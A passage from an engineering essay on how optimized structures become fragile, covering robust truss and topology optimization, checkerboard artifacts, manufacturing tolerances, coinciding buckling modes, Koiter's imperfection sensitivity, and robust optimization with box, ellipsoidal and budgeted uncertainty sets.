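The cantilever was optimized again using the 12 nodes of the optimal truss and all 66 possible bars between them. Compliance under the main load rose by 0.24 percent. Under stray loads of 10 percent of the main load, 20 times as large as the one that had revealed the first truss's weakness, compliance was at most 3 percent above the original optimum.

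The ellipsoid leaves out the important case in which the full main load and a full stray load act together. Their figures imply only that the compliance would then stay below about 2.1 times its design value. That is still a great improvement on the first truss, but the 3 percent applies only to a stray load acting alone.

The last set of examples shows that making a truss robust can also require a large loss of stiffness. Each truss has three, four or five fixed nodes on the ground and the same number of free nodes above them. Nearly horizontal forces push on the upper free nodes in directions that would twist the structure. In one version the forces act together as a single listed load, and in the other each force is a separate load. The table gives the highest compliance of each truss, relative to the compliance of the ordinary optimum under its listed loads.

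| Top nodes and listed loads | Ordinary truss, stray loads up to 10% | Ordinary truss, stray loads up to 30% | Robust truss, listed loads | Robust truss, stray loads up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, forces together | 7.5 | 67.8 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 4, forces together | 12.2 | 109.9 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 5, forces together | 2.7 | 24.6 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 3, forces separately | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
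| 4, forces separately | 4.2 | 37.7 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 5, forces separately | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

When the forces act together, the ordinary truss needs almost no material in the horizontal bars along its top. With three top nodes, those bars contain 0.0012 percent of the material. The robust truss has about 0.1 percent there and performs 0.3 percent worse. Tripling the stray loads multiplies the ordinary truss's compliance by nine, as the square law predicts.

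When the forces act separately, the robust trusses are 9, 29 and 56 percent worse on the listed loads. This is probably because the ellipsoid then contains not only small stray loads but also unlisted, full-size mixtures of the listed loads, such as all three forces acting at once, each at 58 percent of its strength and in either direction. Resisting these mixtures takes far more material than resisting small stray loads.

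The row for three separate forces supports this explanation. The ordinary truss has the same worst compliance whether stray loads reach 10 or 30 percent, so its worst load must be a mixture. With five forces, the robust truss lowers the worst compliance only from 1.69 to 1.56 but raises the compliance under the listed loads from 1 to 1.56. That is a bad trade unless the mixtures can occur.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski would have preferred a set containing only the listed loads and the small stray ones, but used an ellipsoid because they could solve the resulting problem efficiently. So part of the 56 percent is due to mathematical convenience. As a compromise, they proposed finding the lowest achievable worst-case compliance, then allowing, say, 10 percent more to improve performance on the listed loads.

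Yonekura and Kanno point out that the method also requires knowing in advance which nodes will exist, because a stray load at a node forces the truss to include that node. Keeping the nodes of the ordinary optimum, as in the repaired cantilever, can miss a better robust layout. If stray loads act only at some nodes, the optimizer may add other nodes that are again unstable. Yonekura and Kanno therefore let the set of loads change with the layout, so that stray loads act on a node only if it is part of the truss.

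### Varying the density of a mesh

For solid parts, engineers usually divide the available space into thousands of small cells, called finite elements, and give each a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A common rule for the stiffness of an element's material is:

E(ρ) = E_min + ρ³(E₀ − E_min)

E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material. E_min is a tiny stiffness, typically a millionth of E₀, that keeps the equations solvable where elements are empty. Because density is cubed, an element of density 0.5 uses half the material but has only about an eighth of the stiffness. Intermediate densities therefore give little stiffness for the material they use, and the optimizer tends towards solid and empty elements.

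Wang, Aage and Sigmund (2026), in *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Start with a density for every element.
2. Average each density with its neighbours (the filter), then push the result towards 0 or 1 (the projection).
3. Calculate how the part deforms under the listed load.
4. Calculate how much a little more material in each element would reduce the compliance.
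5. Move material to where it helps most, within the volume limit, and return to step 2.

The optimization stops after at most 400 rounds. The benefit calculated in step 4 depends on how much the element deforms under the listed load. An element that barely deforms loses its material, just as an unstrained bar does in a truss.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, optimized a two-dimensional cantilever for a load at mid-height, using 40 percent of the available space. They then moved the load down to 35 percent and 20 percent of the height and compared the cantilever's compliance with that of the best design they had found for each position. The excess was 2,075 times the best compliance at 35 percent and 17,243 times at 20 percent.

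These enormous figures depend on the arbitrary value of E_min, because the moved load presses on elements that the optimizer has emptied and so has practically no support. When Yang and Wang required a solid strip two elements wide along the loaded edge, the excess fell to 4 percent and 14 percent.

They also reconstructed 36 published examples whose descriptions left some detail open, such as the exact position of a load or the width of a support. In 26 of them, the design for the most obvious reading failed at least one other plausible reading, usually because its compliance was more than 5 percent above the best known. Some of these failures came from their own problem setup, but 20 remained after they added solid regions around the possible load points and removed loads and supports at single nodes.

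In the two-dimensional examples, the excess was either at most 5 percent or more than tenfold. Shifting the load slightly in a test could therefore give reassuring results until the load reaches the end of the support.

A load can also act at the specified location but in a different direction. *Topology optimization of shipboard components for Navy shock certification* (2026) describes a frame optimized for stiffness under a static load in one direction, meant to represent a shock. In the full shock calculation, the frame's response exceeded the limit in all three directions, by a factor of 2.75 in the worst direction. The optimizer had increased stiffness in the specified direction by reducing it in the transverse one.

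Kočvara (2013), in *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, quotes an industrial engineer who, when using topology optimization software, always tests the given loads turned by up to 30 degrees as well. At 30 degrees, the sideways component is half as large as the load itself, so this is a fairly severe test.

Kočvara automated the practice. His algorithm calculates the most harmful small change to each load and adds the changed load to the list if it raises the compliance by more than 5 percent. It then reruns the optimizer and repeats these steps until no such change remains. The method needs only standard software and a few small additional calculations, because the changed forces act at the same nodes as the listed ones. It therefore doesn't account for stray forces at other nodes.

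### Checkerboards

The density method can also exploit an error in the evaluator. Without a filter, its designs often contain regions where solid and empty elements alternate in a checkerboard pattern. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that researchers once believed these patterns were some kind of optimal fine structure. Two studies in the mid-1990s showed that the finite-element calculation overestimated their stiffness.

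Two solid squares in a real structure that touch only at a corner would turn about that point like a hinge, or break there. The model instead gives them a shared node at the corner, which transmits force between them. The simplest elements also have edges that stay straight, so the model can't represent the deformation that would show how weak the contact is. It therefore overestimates the stiffness of this corner-to-corner pattern, and the optimizer fills whole regions with it.

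More detailed elements, with eight or nine nodes instead of four, reduce the error but take much more computing time. They don't prevent checkerboards if the rule for stiffness penalizes intermediate densities too strongly. In one example, the exponent in this rule had to be below 2.29 to prevent them, whereas the usual exponent is 3. Sigmund and Petersson warn against smoothing the finished picture, which removes the visible pattern without fixing the underlying problem.

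Filters work during the search. A density filter replaces each element's density with a weighted average over the elements within a radius R:

ρ̃ = (w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with wᵢ = R − dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance to element i, and all elements have the same size. With a radius of 1.5 elements, a checkerboard becomes an almost even grey, with densities of 0.48 and 0.52. Under the cubic rule, this grey has about an eighth of the stiffness of solid material, so the pattern no longer has an advantage. *Filters in topology optimization* (Bourdin, 2001) proved that the filtered problem has a solution and that finite-element results can converge to it.

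That proof matters because the unfiltered problem generally has no best design. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones usually makes a structure stiffer for the same volume, so refining the mesh produces finer detail. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam whose layout becomes much more intricate when the mesh grows from 600 to 5,400 elements. The filter also prevents this by setting a minimum scale for the features.

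Newer methods can bring back the error of overestimated stiffness. Groen, Langelaar and colleagues report it in *Higher-order multi-resolution topology optimization using the finite cell method* and again use filters against it.

### Parts that come out too thin or too thick

A carefully optimized part can be useless if the factory makes it slightly wrong. Sigmund, in *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization*, shows a microscopic light guide that a badly focused electron beam had produced with oversized holes. Small features had merged, and nobody even tested the device. (It had no practical purpose, having been made for a colleague's retirement.)

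Sigmund's remedy is to evaluate three versions of each design: one as drawn, one with its edges thinned, and one with its edges thickened. The optimizer then improves whichever performs worst. When stiffness is the only objective, this adds little, because the thinned version is always the least stiff and is therefore the only one optimized.

The approach matters more for compliant mechanisms, which move by bending instead of turning on hinges. Ordinary optimization tends to give them "hinges" where two solid regions touch at a single point. The model overestimates the stiffness of these hinges, much as it does with checkerboards. Slight over-etching during manufacturing then cuts the mechanism apart.

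Sigmund's first attempt at a robust mechanism optimized the worst case among three versions of the design, one as drawn, one thinned and one thickened. The optimizer exploited this formulation. The limit on material applied only to the version as drawn, which performed better than the other two and so did not affect the worst case. The optimizer added grey patches that did little in that version but became extra solid material in the thickened one. The thinned version had no point hinges, but the thickened one was extremely bulky, and Sigmund had to revise the formulation.

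*Multimode grating couplers via foundry-compliant inverse design* (2026) applies the idea to an optical component that passes light into or out of a chip. An etching error of 10 percent seriously degraded the ordinary design's performance. The robust version, optimized for a weighted average of performance across the correct, over-etched and under-etched shapes, performed about 25 percent better with that error. At one wavelength, it transmitted 63 percent of the light when made correctly, 57 percent when over-etched and 66 percent when under-etched.

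Wang and colleagues use a cheaper approach that doesn't calculate several versions. If Φ is the compliance, their method minimizes approximately:

Φ + κ · max|ψ|

The quantity ψ measures how strongly the compliance depends on material at each point. Suppose manufacturing errors can add or remove material amounting to a fraction κ of the design space. The worst small error is concentrated at the most sensitive point, and the second term estimates the resulting increase in compliance. For compliance, computing this term takes only one additional calculation per round, using the same stiffness matrix.

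They tested an L-shaped beam and a compliant mechanism by removing or adding material at the most sensitive places first. The robust designs deteriorated less than the ordinary ones in every test, and their losses stayed below the predicted limit as long as the error was no larger than the κ used in the optimization. The penalty also reduced the stress concentration at the beam's inner corner, although neither the objective nor the constraints included stress.

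A part can also have the right thickness but end up slightly out of place. Topology optimization often produces slender members, which can buckle and are sensitive to such misplacement. *Robust topology optimization accounting for misplacement of material*, by Jansen, Lombaert and colleagues, therefore includes small shifts of material in the optimization.

### Losing a member

A design scores no better on compliance under a listed load for having a second path for the force. Sigmund and Petersson give the example of a structure in simple tension, for which one thick bar has the same compliance as several thin bars with the same total area. If one bar breaks, however, the single-bar structure loses all its stiffness, while a structure of four equal bars keeps three quarters of it.

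To design for such damage, engineers calculate the compliance with one member or one patch of material missing, repeat this for many possible locations, and minimize either the worst result or the average. Every location requires its own calculation, so they often use a reduced list of locations.

*A 140 line MATLAB code for topology optimization problems with probabilistic parameters* (2025) optimizes a beam for its average compliance when one square patch is missing, considering only 60 positions for the patch. The average compliance was 380.03 over those 60 positions, but 490.58, or 29 percent higher, over all possible positions. Compliance becomes very large when the missing patch cuts through a main support.

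Anyone who looked only at the reduced list would have overestimated the damaged beam's stiffness. However, the gap doesn't prove that the beam is strong only at the 60 listed positions, since those positions may be milder on average for any design.

### Optimized parts in use

Industry has used topology optimization for decades, and Sigmund and Petersson wrote in 1998 that it had matured enough for many industrial problems. This suggests that engineers can make working parts from its results. Kočvara's example of rotated loads shows one way they add protection that the original problem lacks.

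Thore, Holmberg and Klarbring (2015), in *Large-scale robust topology optimization under load-uncertainty*, still describe optimized structures as often sensitive to loads left out of the optimization. They write that in extreme cases, a load only very slightly different from one included in the optimization may cause collapse. Holmberg worked at the aircraft manufacturer Saab, so the concern extends beyond academia.

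Almost all the evidence for this fragility comes from calculations on designs exactly as the optimizer produced them. Engineers normally redraw such a design and check it under further loads before manufacture, and these steps can restore some of the missing material. The studies of trusses and meshes don't report how many designs failed in service, so they don't show how often these steps miss a weakness.

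## How optimization makes separate failure modes coincide

Light, stiff structures consist largely of slender members, which can buckle in compression as the 40 mm² rod did. Suppose a straight column bends very slightly. The load then acts off-centre and tends to bend it further, while the column's stiffness tends to straighten it. Both effects grow in proportion to the bend, so only the load determines which is larger. Below the buckling load the column straightens again, and above it the bend grows.

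Most structures can buckle in several shapes, called modes, each with its own buckling load. A thin-walled tube, for example, can bow as a whole, or its wall can wrinkle while the tube stays straight. The mode with the lowest load occurs first.

### Why the buckling loads converge

If a tube's length and amount of metal are fixed, making it wider also makes its wall thinner. The load at which the tube bows is proportional to the square of its radius, while the load at which the wall wrinkles is inversely proportional to that square. The table gives both loads as multiples of their value at the radius where they are equal.

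| Radius | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load for bowing | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| Load for wrinkling | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Predicted collapse load | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

At a radius of 1.1, the tube's wall wrinkles at a load far below the one that would make the tube bow. Narrowing the tube a little trades some of its excess resistance to bowing for a thicker wall. An optimizer continues until both failures occur at the same load. In an early design method, engineers assumed that the lightest structure was one in which several failure modes occurred together, and calculated the dimensions from that assumption.

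The best tube is also sensitive to small errors in its radius. The pipe insulation had a nearly flat cost curve around its optimum, but the tube's collapse load peaks sharply where the two curves cross. A radius 5 percent too large or too small lowers that load by almost 10 percent.

The argument requires a dimension that trades resistance to one failure mode against resistance to another. If tubes come only in a few sizes, or if some other limit sets the radius, the modes need not coincide.

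Prabha and Kumar (2026), in *Topology optimization with buckling constraints*, give precise figures for a column clamped at both ends, with a fixed volume of material that the optimizer can distribute along its length. In their units, a uniform column buckles at 3.29 in its first mode and at 6.73 in its second. The best column has a buckling load of 4.36 in both. The optimizer raised the lower load by a third and gave up about a third of the higher one, which had no effect on the score. (Olhoff and Rasmussen first showed that the two modes coincide in this column.)

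Larger structures can have more coinciding modes. Prabha and Kumar report three for a reinforced wall and four for a hinged plate under a sideways load. They found these by adjusting an optimized design until its lowest buckling loads agreed, and they warn that the adjusted design isn't necessarily the true optimum. But the loads were already close before the adjustment, with the plate's seven lowest within 13 percent of one another.

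Coinciding modes are a problem even when they don't affect each other, because each one is an active constraint and the structure fails early if the calculation overstates any of the buckling loads. In many structures, the modes also make each other worse.

### Two harmless modes that combine badly

A structure can buckle without collapsing. The skin of an aircraft panel, for example, can wrinkle between its stiffeners and still carry load, because the stiffeners take over part of the skin's share.

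*On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) mentions two classic cases, the stiffened plate and the Augusti model, in which such reserves disappear when buckling loads come close together. The Augusti model is simple enough to work through here.

In the Augusti model, a rigid upright bar stands on a joint and carries a weight at the top. It can tilt north–south or east–west, and a spring resists each tilt. Let p be the weight divided by the buckling load, and θ the tilt in radians. If the bar can tilt only north–south, it balances approximately when:

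p = 1 + θ²/6

The weight it can support rises with the tilt, so a slightly overloaded bar leans a little and then holds.

If both springs are equally stiff, the bar can also fall diagonally. For the same energy in the springs, a diagonal tilt lowers the weight slightly further, and the balance becomes:

p = 1 − θ²/6

The weight the bar can support now falls as it tilts, so once it starts to tilt, it collapses. Neither mode alone would cause this collapse. If one spring is 10 percent stiffer than the other, the bar remains stable until the load is about 2.5 percent above the lower buckling load. Separating the modes therefore helps, but a small separation gives only a small reserve.

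In a stiffened panel, the interaction has a more direct cause. Lillico, Butler and colleagues explain in *Optimum design and testing of a post-buckled stiffened panel* that wrinkles in the skin reduce the bending stiffness of the whole panel. The panel then bows at a lower load and may fail suddenly. They add that the usual optimization procedure typically makes the skin wrinkle and the panel bow at almost the same load.

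### What a small flaw costs

The buckling load applies to a perfect structure. A real one is slightly crooked, or its load acts slightly off-centre. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out in his 1945 thesis how much such flaws matter. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, write the load near buckling as:

λ/λ₁ = 1 − Δ/ξ + αξ + βξ²

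Here λ is the load, λ₁ is the buckling load of the perfect structure, Δ is the size of the flaw and ξ is the sideways deflection. The coefficients α and β are the slope and curvature of the load after buckling. Because of the term Δ/ξ, a flawed structure deflects as soon as it is loaded, before the load reaches λ₁.

If α is zero and β is positive, as for a simple column, the load keeps rising and a small flaw does little harm. Two other cases are unstable.

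In the asymmetric case, the structure loses strength if it buckles in one direction. Leaving out β, the load in that direction is:

λ/λ₁ = 1 − Δ/ξ − |α|ξ

The load peaks where its derivative, Δ/ξ² − |α|, is zero. This gives ξ = √(Δ/|α|). At that deflection both subtracted terms equal √(|α|Δ), so the highest load the structure can carry is:

1 − 2√(|α|Δ)

In the symmetric case, α is zero and β is negative, so the structure loses strength in both directions. The load is 1 − Δ/ξ − |β|ξ², which peaks where ξ³ = Δ/(2|β|). Substituting this deflection gives a highest load of:

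1 − 1.5(2|β|)^(1/3) Δ^(2/3)

This is Koiter's two-thirds power law. The table shows the loss of strength in both cases when |α| or |β| equals 1.

| Size of flaw, Δ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, asymmetric case | 2.0% | 6.3% | 20% |
| Loss, symmetric case | 0.4% | 1.9% | 8.8% |

The smallest flaws do the most damage relative to their size. Building a structure ten times as precisely reduces the loss by a factor of only 3.2 in the asymmetric case and 4.6 in the symmetric one, so greater manufacturing precision is a poor remedy.

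For the Augusti bar with equal springs, β is −1/6. If the bar starts out leaning diagonally by 0.01 radians, just over half a degree, it loses about 5 percent of its buckling load.

### Trusses and columns with many modes

In *Worst shapes of imperfections for space trusses with many simultaneously buckling members*, Peek and Triantafyllidis extend the theory to trusses in which every compressed member reaches its buckling load at once, which they describe as a common result of optimization. Their method finds the combination of small flaws that weakens a given truss the most.

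The loss again grows as the two-thirds power of the flaw's size when members are slightly curved or attached off-centre. Misplaced joints and members of the wrong length matter less, because the loss they cause is at most proportional to the size of the error. In most of the trusses, only a few members buckled in the worst case, although many were at their limit.

The trusses became more sensitive to flaws as the buckling load of the members approached that of the truss as a whole. When the two loads are equal, the formula gives infinite sensitivity. Peek and Triantafyllidis caution that the range of flaws the formula covers shrinks to nothing there, so the result means only that the formula no longer applies. They also mention a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at an estimated 40 percent of its theoretical buckling load.

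Yielding and buckling can coincide too. Kouhia and colleagues design a column whose cost is proportional to its volume and to the strength of its steel. The cheapest column that passes separate checks for yielding and buckling reaches both limits exactly at the design load.

In the more detailed model, compression uses up part of the steel's capacity, which leaves the column less stiff in bending. If λ is the load as a fraction of the design load, the column keeps a fraction 1 − λ² of its original bending stiffness. A perfectly straight column therefore buckles when λ = 1 − λ², which is 62 percent of the load for which it passed both checks. This figure may be too pessimistic, because steel that kept its full stiffness until it yielded would carry more. Even so, separate checks can miss a combined failure.

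They then minimized cost and sensitivity to flaws together, and required the column to carry its load with a flaw present. For a typical design load, the result was always a thicker column made of the weakest steel allowed.

### How engineers discovered the problem

In the early twentieth century, aircraft and rocket designers began to use thin metal shells to carry loads. *Advances in Shell Buckling* (Thompson, 2014) reports that in careful laboratory tests, cylindrical and spherical shells collapsed violently at about a quarter of the predicted load.

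Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed around 1940 that a shell can stay buckled at loads far below its predicted buckling load. They suggested using the lowest such load as a rough guide for design. In 1942 Tsien proposed a different rule, based on energy, but he withdrew it five years later. Thompson credits Koiter's thesis with the main explanation, that small errors in a shell's shape are enough to cause the early collapse. Koiter wrote the thesis in Dutch, and English translations appeared only in 1967 and 1970.

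A perfect spherical shell has the same weakness as an optimized structure, even if nobody has optimized it by computer. Thompson and Sieber (2015), in *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures*, describe how such a shell under external pressure has several buckling modes at exactly the same load, and more of them the thinner its wall. The modes coincide because of the sphere's symmetry.

In one of the tests they describe, at the California Institute of Technology in 1939, E. E. Sechler and W. Bollay modeled the dome of the Palomar Observatory with a brass hemisphere that had a radius of 18 inches and a wall 0.02 inches thick. They put it under pressure in a bath of mercury, and it buckled into a small dimple at about a quarter of the theoretical pressure. A large storage sphere in a later series of tests buckled at about a tenth of the theoretical pressure, but it had seams and manholes,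 so it was a weaker test of the theory.

Thompson and his colleague Giles Hunt applied Koiter's ideas to design. In *Dangers of structural optimization* (1974), they argued that the further a designer optimizes, the more unstable the buckling becomes. They returned to the subject in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design* (1977), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. In 1981 the engineer David Bushnell published a survey of shell buckling subtitled *Pitfall for Designers*.

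Researchers are still working out why cylinders are so sensitive to imperfections. Yang and Schneider (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, simulated a cylinder with a single smooth dent and slowly compressed it from the ends. A dent as deep as the wall is thick could make the cylinder buckle at half the compression that a perfect one withstands.

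Deeper or wider dents were not always worse. At exactly half the perfect cylinder's buckling limit, a dent of a particular depth caused buckling only if its width was between 0.82 and 0.99 times a standard length for the shell. Yang and Schneider found that small changes in the dent switch which of several instabilities comes first, so the buckling limit can jump. Koiter's smooth power law is an approximation for very small flaws and doesn't describe these jumps.

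### A column optimized in several ways

Ferrari and Sigmund tested the effect of adding buckling to the optimization problem. Their column was three times as tall as it was wide, with a fixed base and a load at the top. The optimizer distributed material among 1,504 possible bars to minimize compliance. After each optimization, they simulated the column's full response with an extra sideways force of 0.1 percent of the main load, which the optimizer had not accounted for.

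The table gives their results for a truss, whose joints turn freely. Loads are multiples of the main load.

| Design | Compliance | Predicted buckling load | Highest load reached | Highest load relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, all bars equal | 150.8 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 1.05 |
| No buckling constraint | 31.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Buckling load at least the initial one | 32.1 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 0.90 |
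| Buckling load at least twice the initial one | 33.4 | 13.9 | 12.2 | 0.88 |
| Behaviour after buckling constrained | 37.9 | 25.6 | 27.5 | 1.08 |

(The simulations ended soon after the predicted load if the column was still standing, so a ratio above 1 isn't necessarily the column's limit.)

Without a buckling constraint, the optimizer cut compliance by about 80 percent but left only 16 percent of the initial buckling load. It had gathered the material into long bars close to the centre line, with few connections between them. Adding a buckling constraint restored the initial load with only 2 percent more compliance, but it exposed another failure. Under a tiny sideways force, the column failed at 90 percent of the predicted load, or 88 percent with a stricter constraint. In the stricter case, bars at the foot slipped out of line and the column suddenly lost its strength.

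Even so, the weaker of the two columns with a buckling constraint carried more than five times as much as the column without one. An ordinary safety factor of 1.5 would cover a 12 percent shortfall. The danger arises when an engineer trusts the predicted load and reduces the safety factor, or when a column has larger flaws than those in the simulation.

The formulas above explain only part of the shortfall. For the column that failed at 90 percent, Ferrari and Sigmund report an α of 0.0003 and a positive β, which would imply almost no loss. These coefficients describe one mode at a time. An interaction between several modes or bars is a plausible cause of the rest of the shortfall, although the study doesn't isolate it.

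They fixed this by constraining α and β directly, so that the optimizer had to keep the slope after buckling practically zero and the curvature positive. The optimizer then spread material over 674 bars, compared with 140 in the column without a buckling constraint. The shortfall disappeared, but compliance was 20.5 percent higher than without any buckling constraint. Part of that increase came from raising the buckling load, since the predicted load also rose to 3.7 times its initial value.

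With rigid joints, the columns with an ordinary buckling constraint fell short by only 1 to 2 percent. Removing this shortfall raised compliance by 37.4 percent, an increase that seems justified only if the designer also needs the extra buckling load.

Another of their examples, an L-shaped frame with a load on its corner, shows that optimization isn't always the cause of early failure. The initial frame, with material spread evenly, already failed about 13 percent below its predicted buckling load. After optimization with a buckling constraint, it failed about 10 percent below. So Thompson and Hunt's warning describes a tendency whose strength depends on the structure.

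### Optimized panels and shells in the laboratory

Physical tests of optimized structures are rarer than simulations. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels* (2001), Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels with a fast optimization program that uses buckling loads from simple linear theory.

In all five, the modes interacted significantly in the final failure. Butler and colleagues highlight a "violently unstable and unpredictable" failure that combined bowing of the whole panel with buckling of the stiffeners. It could occur even when the first wrinkles in the skin had pushed the panel the other way.

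Lillico and colleagues, from the same group, had used the same program but allowed for an initial bow of about 1 mm, in either direction, in a panel 539 mm long. They also kept the modes apart on purpose. They designed the skin to wrinkle at 60 percent of the 69 kN design load, while the panel as a whole stayed straight enough to carry the rest of the load.

The program predicted failure at 68 kN for the less favourable bow. A more detailed simulation of the laboratory conditions gave 65 kN for that bow, 71 kN for a flat panel and 79 kN for a bow in the other direction. The group then tested four panels to failure and found the results close enough to the predictions to call the program satisfactory for preliminary design. Early wrinkling may also have the advantage that visible wrinkles can warn of an overload before the panel collapses.

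Cylinders offer a stronger counterexample. Ning and Pellegrino (2015), in *Imperfection-insensitive axially loaded thin cylindrical shells*, let an evolutionary algorithm choose the cross-section of a thin shell, which didn't have to be a circle. The algorithm calculated the buckling load of each candidate both in perfect form and with flaws, and used the lowest of these as the score:

maximize the smallest of λ(perfect), λ(flaw 1), λ(flaw 2), …

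A shape that was strong only when perfect therefore scored badly. The search produced shells with wavy walls, which kept a larger fraction of the strength they would have if perfect than any earlier cylinder with a single unstiffened wall, and also withstood higher stresses.

The Caltech group then built wavy composite shells, measured their flaws and loaded them until they buckled, according to its project page, *Imperfection-Insensitive Axially Loaded Cylindrical Shells*. The tests confirmed that the shells were insensitive to flaws. The wavy shells were also more efficient for their mass than even a perfect circular cylinder, and than most stiffened cylinders. This may be partly because the waves break the symmetry of the circle.

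A design can be both highly optimized and tolerant of flaws. The circular cylinder is a poor choice when flaws are included in the evaluation, but evaluating only perfect shells gives a search no basis for rejecting it.

The designer still has to decide which flaws to include. In Yang and Schneider's simulations, the largest dent was often not the worst one, so a candidate shell tested only with the largest dent the factory allows could pass and still buckle early because of a smaller dent.

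## Ways to keep a margin, their cost and their limits

### Fixed margins

The simplest way to keep a margin is to tighten a constraint by a fixed amount m before the search starts, replacing g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) + m ≤ 0.

If the constraint holds back the objective, the optimizer uses up any slack under the new limit, just as it would under the old one, and stops only where g(x) + m = 0. The finished design is then inside the original limit by exactly m, and that margin has to protect against everything the problem leaves out.

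Engineers who chose designs by hand often left more reserve than the safety factor required. Suppose a supplier sells steel rods of 50, 75 and 100 mm². For a load of 10 kN and a safety factor of 1.5, an engineer needs 60 mm² and buys the 75 mm² rod, which yields at almost 19 kN. An optimizer that can choose any size returns 60 mm², which yields at 15 kN. Both rods meet the required factor of 1.5, but the reserve falls from about 9 kN to 5 kN. If a factor of 1.5 has proved safe with rods from the catalogue, an optimized rod needs a factor of nearly 1.9 to be equally strong.

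A margin on stress also protects only against failures that depend on stress. Suppose the optimizer can choose the steel too, and one grade has twice the yield stress at the same density. With a safety factor of 1.5, the area falls from 60 to 30 mm², and the rod still yields at 15 kN. But buckling depends on stiffness, and the stronger steel is no stiffer, so halving the area cuts the buckling load of an 18 cm rod from 17.5 to 4.4 kN. The rod keeps its margin against yielding but would buckle if its 10 kN working load were applied in compression.

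### Robust optimization

A fixed margin is the same for every design, although some designs are far more sensitive to errors than others, as the antenna with cancelling weights was. Robust optimization makes the allowance depend on the design. Its general form is:

minimize f(x) subject to g(x, ζ) ≤ 0 for every ζ in U

Here ζ stands for the uncertain data, such as loads or material properties, and U is the set of values the design must withstand. U usually contains infinitely many values, but for many choices of U, the worst case has a simple formula.

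Take a linear constraint, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, in which each coefficient aⱼ can differ from its expected value āⱼ by up to δⱼ. If U is a box, every coefficient can be at its worst at the same time, and the constraint becomes:

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ| ≤ b

An ellipsoidal set leaves out the corners of the box, where many errors are extreme together. The allowance is then smaller:

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + Ω√(δ₁²x₁² + … + δₙ²xₙ²) ≤ b

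The number Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski trace the box version to work by A. L. Soyster in 1973 and consider it too conservative for random errors, because these are very unlikely to all reach their worst values at once.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a third kind of set in 2004, with a "budget of uncertainty" Γ. At most Γ of the n coefficients take their worst values, and the others keep their expected ones. The allowance is the sum of the Γ largest terms δⱼ|xⱼ|. Setting Γ = 0 gives no protection, and setting Γ = n gives the whole box. A linear program stays linear with this set but becomes a somewhat harder type of problem with an ellipsoid.

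Suppose a cargo plane carries 100 crates, and each can weigh up to 10 kg more or less than its labeled weight. The box uncertainty set requires an allowance of 1,000 kg. If the errors are independent and average zero, 530 kg is enough to keep the chance of overloading the plane below one in a million. This corresponds to Ω = 5.3 or, because the crates all have the same maximum error, to Γ = 53.

The saving of 470 kg depends on the weighing errors being independent. If one faulty scale read 10 kg too low for every crate, the cargo is 1,000 kg heavier than labelled, and the smaller allowance fails. If the scale read 12 kg too low, the box fails too.

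Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on a packing problem with 200 items, a weight limit of 4,000 and weights that could each vary by 10 percent. Full protection reduced the value of the packed items by 5.5 percent. A budget of about 37 reduced it by 1.54 percent and kept the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.57 percent, assuming the weight errors were independent and symmetric.

Robust optimization can also demand the impossible. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, give a small example. Two non-negative quantities x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1 and satisfy:

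a·x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + b·x₂ ≥ 1

Suppose a and b are uncertain, but each lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and they always add up to 2. If a is at least 1, the choice x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 works, and otherwise x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 does. But a single choice that works in every case has to satisfy the left condition with a = 0.5 and the right one with b = 0.5. Adding these two conditions gives 1.5(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 2, which is false when x₁ and x₂ add up to 1. The robust problem therefore has no solution, even though every individual case has one.

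The difficulty disappears if the designer can wait to choose x₁ and x₂ until a and b are known. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* describes such "adjustable" problems, in which some decisions are made later and depend on what has happened. These problems are usually too hard to solve exactly, so in practice the later decisions have to follow a simple rule, such as a linear function of the data. Waiting suits stock control, where next month's order can depend on this month's demand. It helps less with a bridge, whose dimensions are mostly fixed once it is built.

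They also point out that the ordinary method assumes the designer is fully responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data lie inside U. Because the method requires nothing outside U, the optimizer leaves no margin at an active robust constraint. Some case in U meets the limit exactly, so a slightly worse case just outside U can violate it.

Their remedy for constraints that can tolerate small violations is to limit how fast things get worse outside the set:

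violation ≤ α · (distance of the data from U)

With α = 2, data three units outside U can violate the constraint by at most six units. This bound prevents a sudden large violation just outside U, but only for quantities that ζ includes. If ζ contains the load and the yield stress, a stress constraint still doesn't account for buckling, whatever U and α are.

Some recent designs use less demanding substitutes for the full guarantee. The 2026 optical coupler was optimized for a weighted average over three etched shapes, so good results for two shapes could in principle offset a poor result for the third.

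### Reliability-based design

Reliability-based design replaces the worst case with a probability. The constraint is:

P(failure) ≤ p

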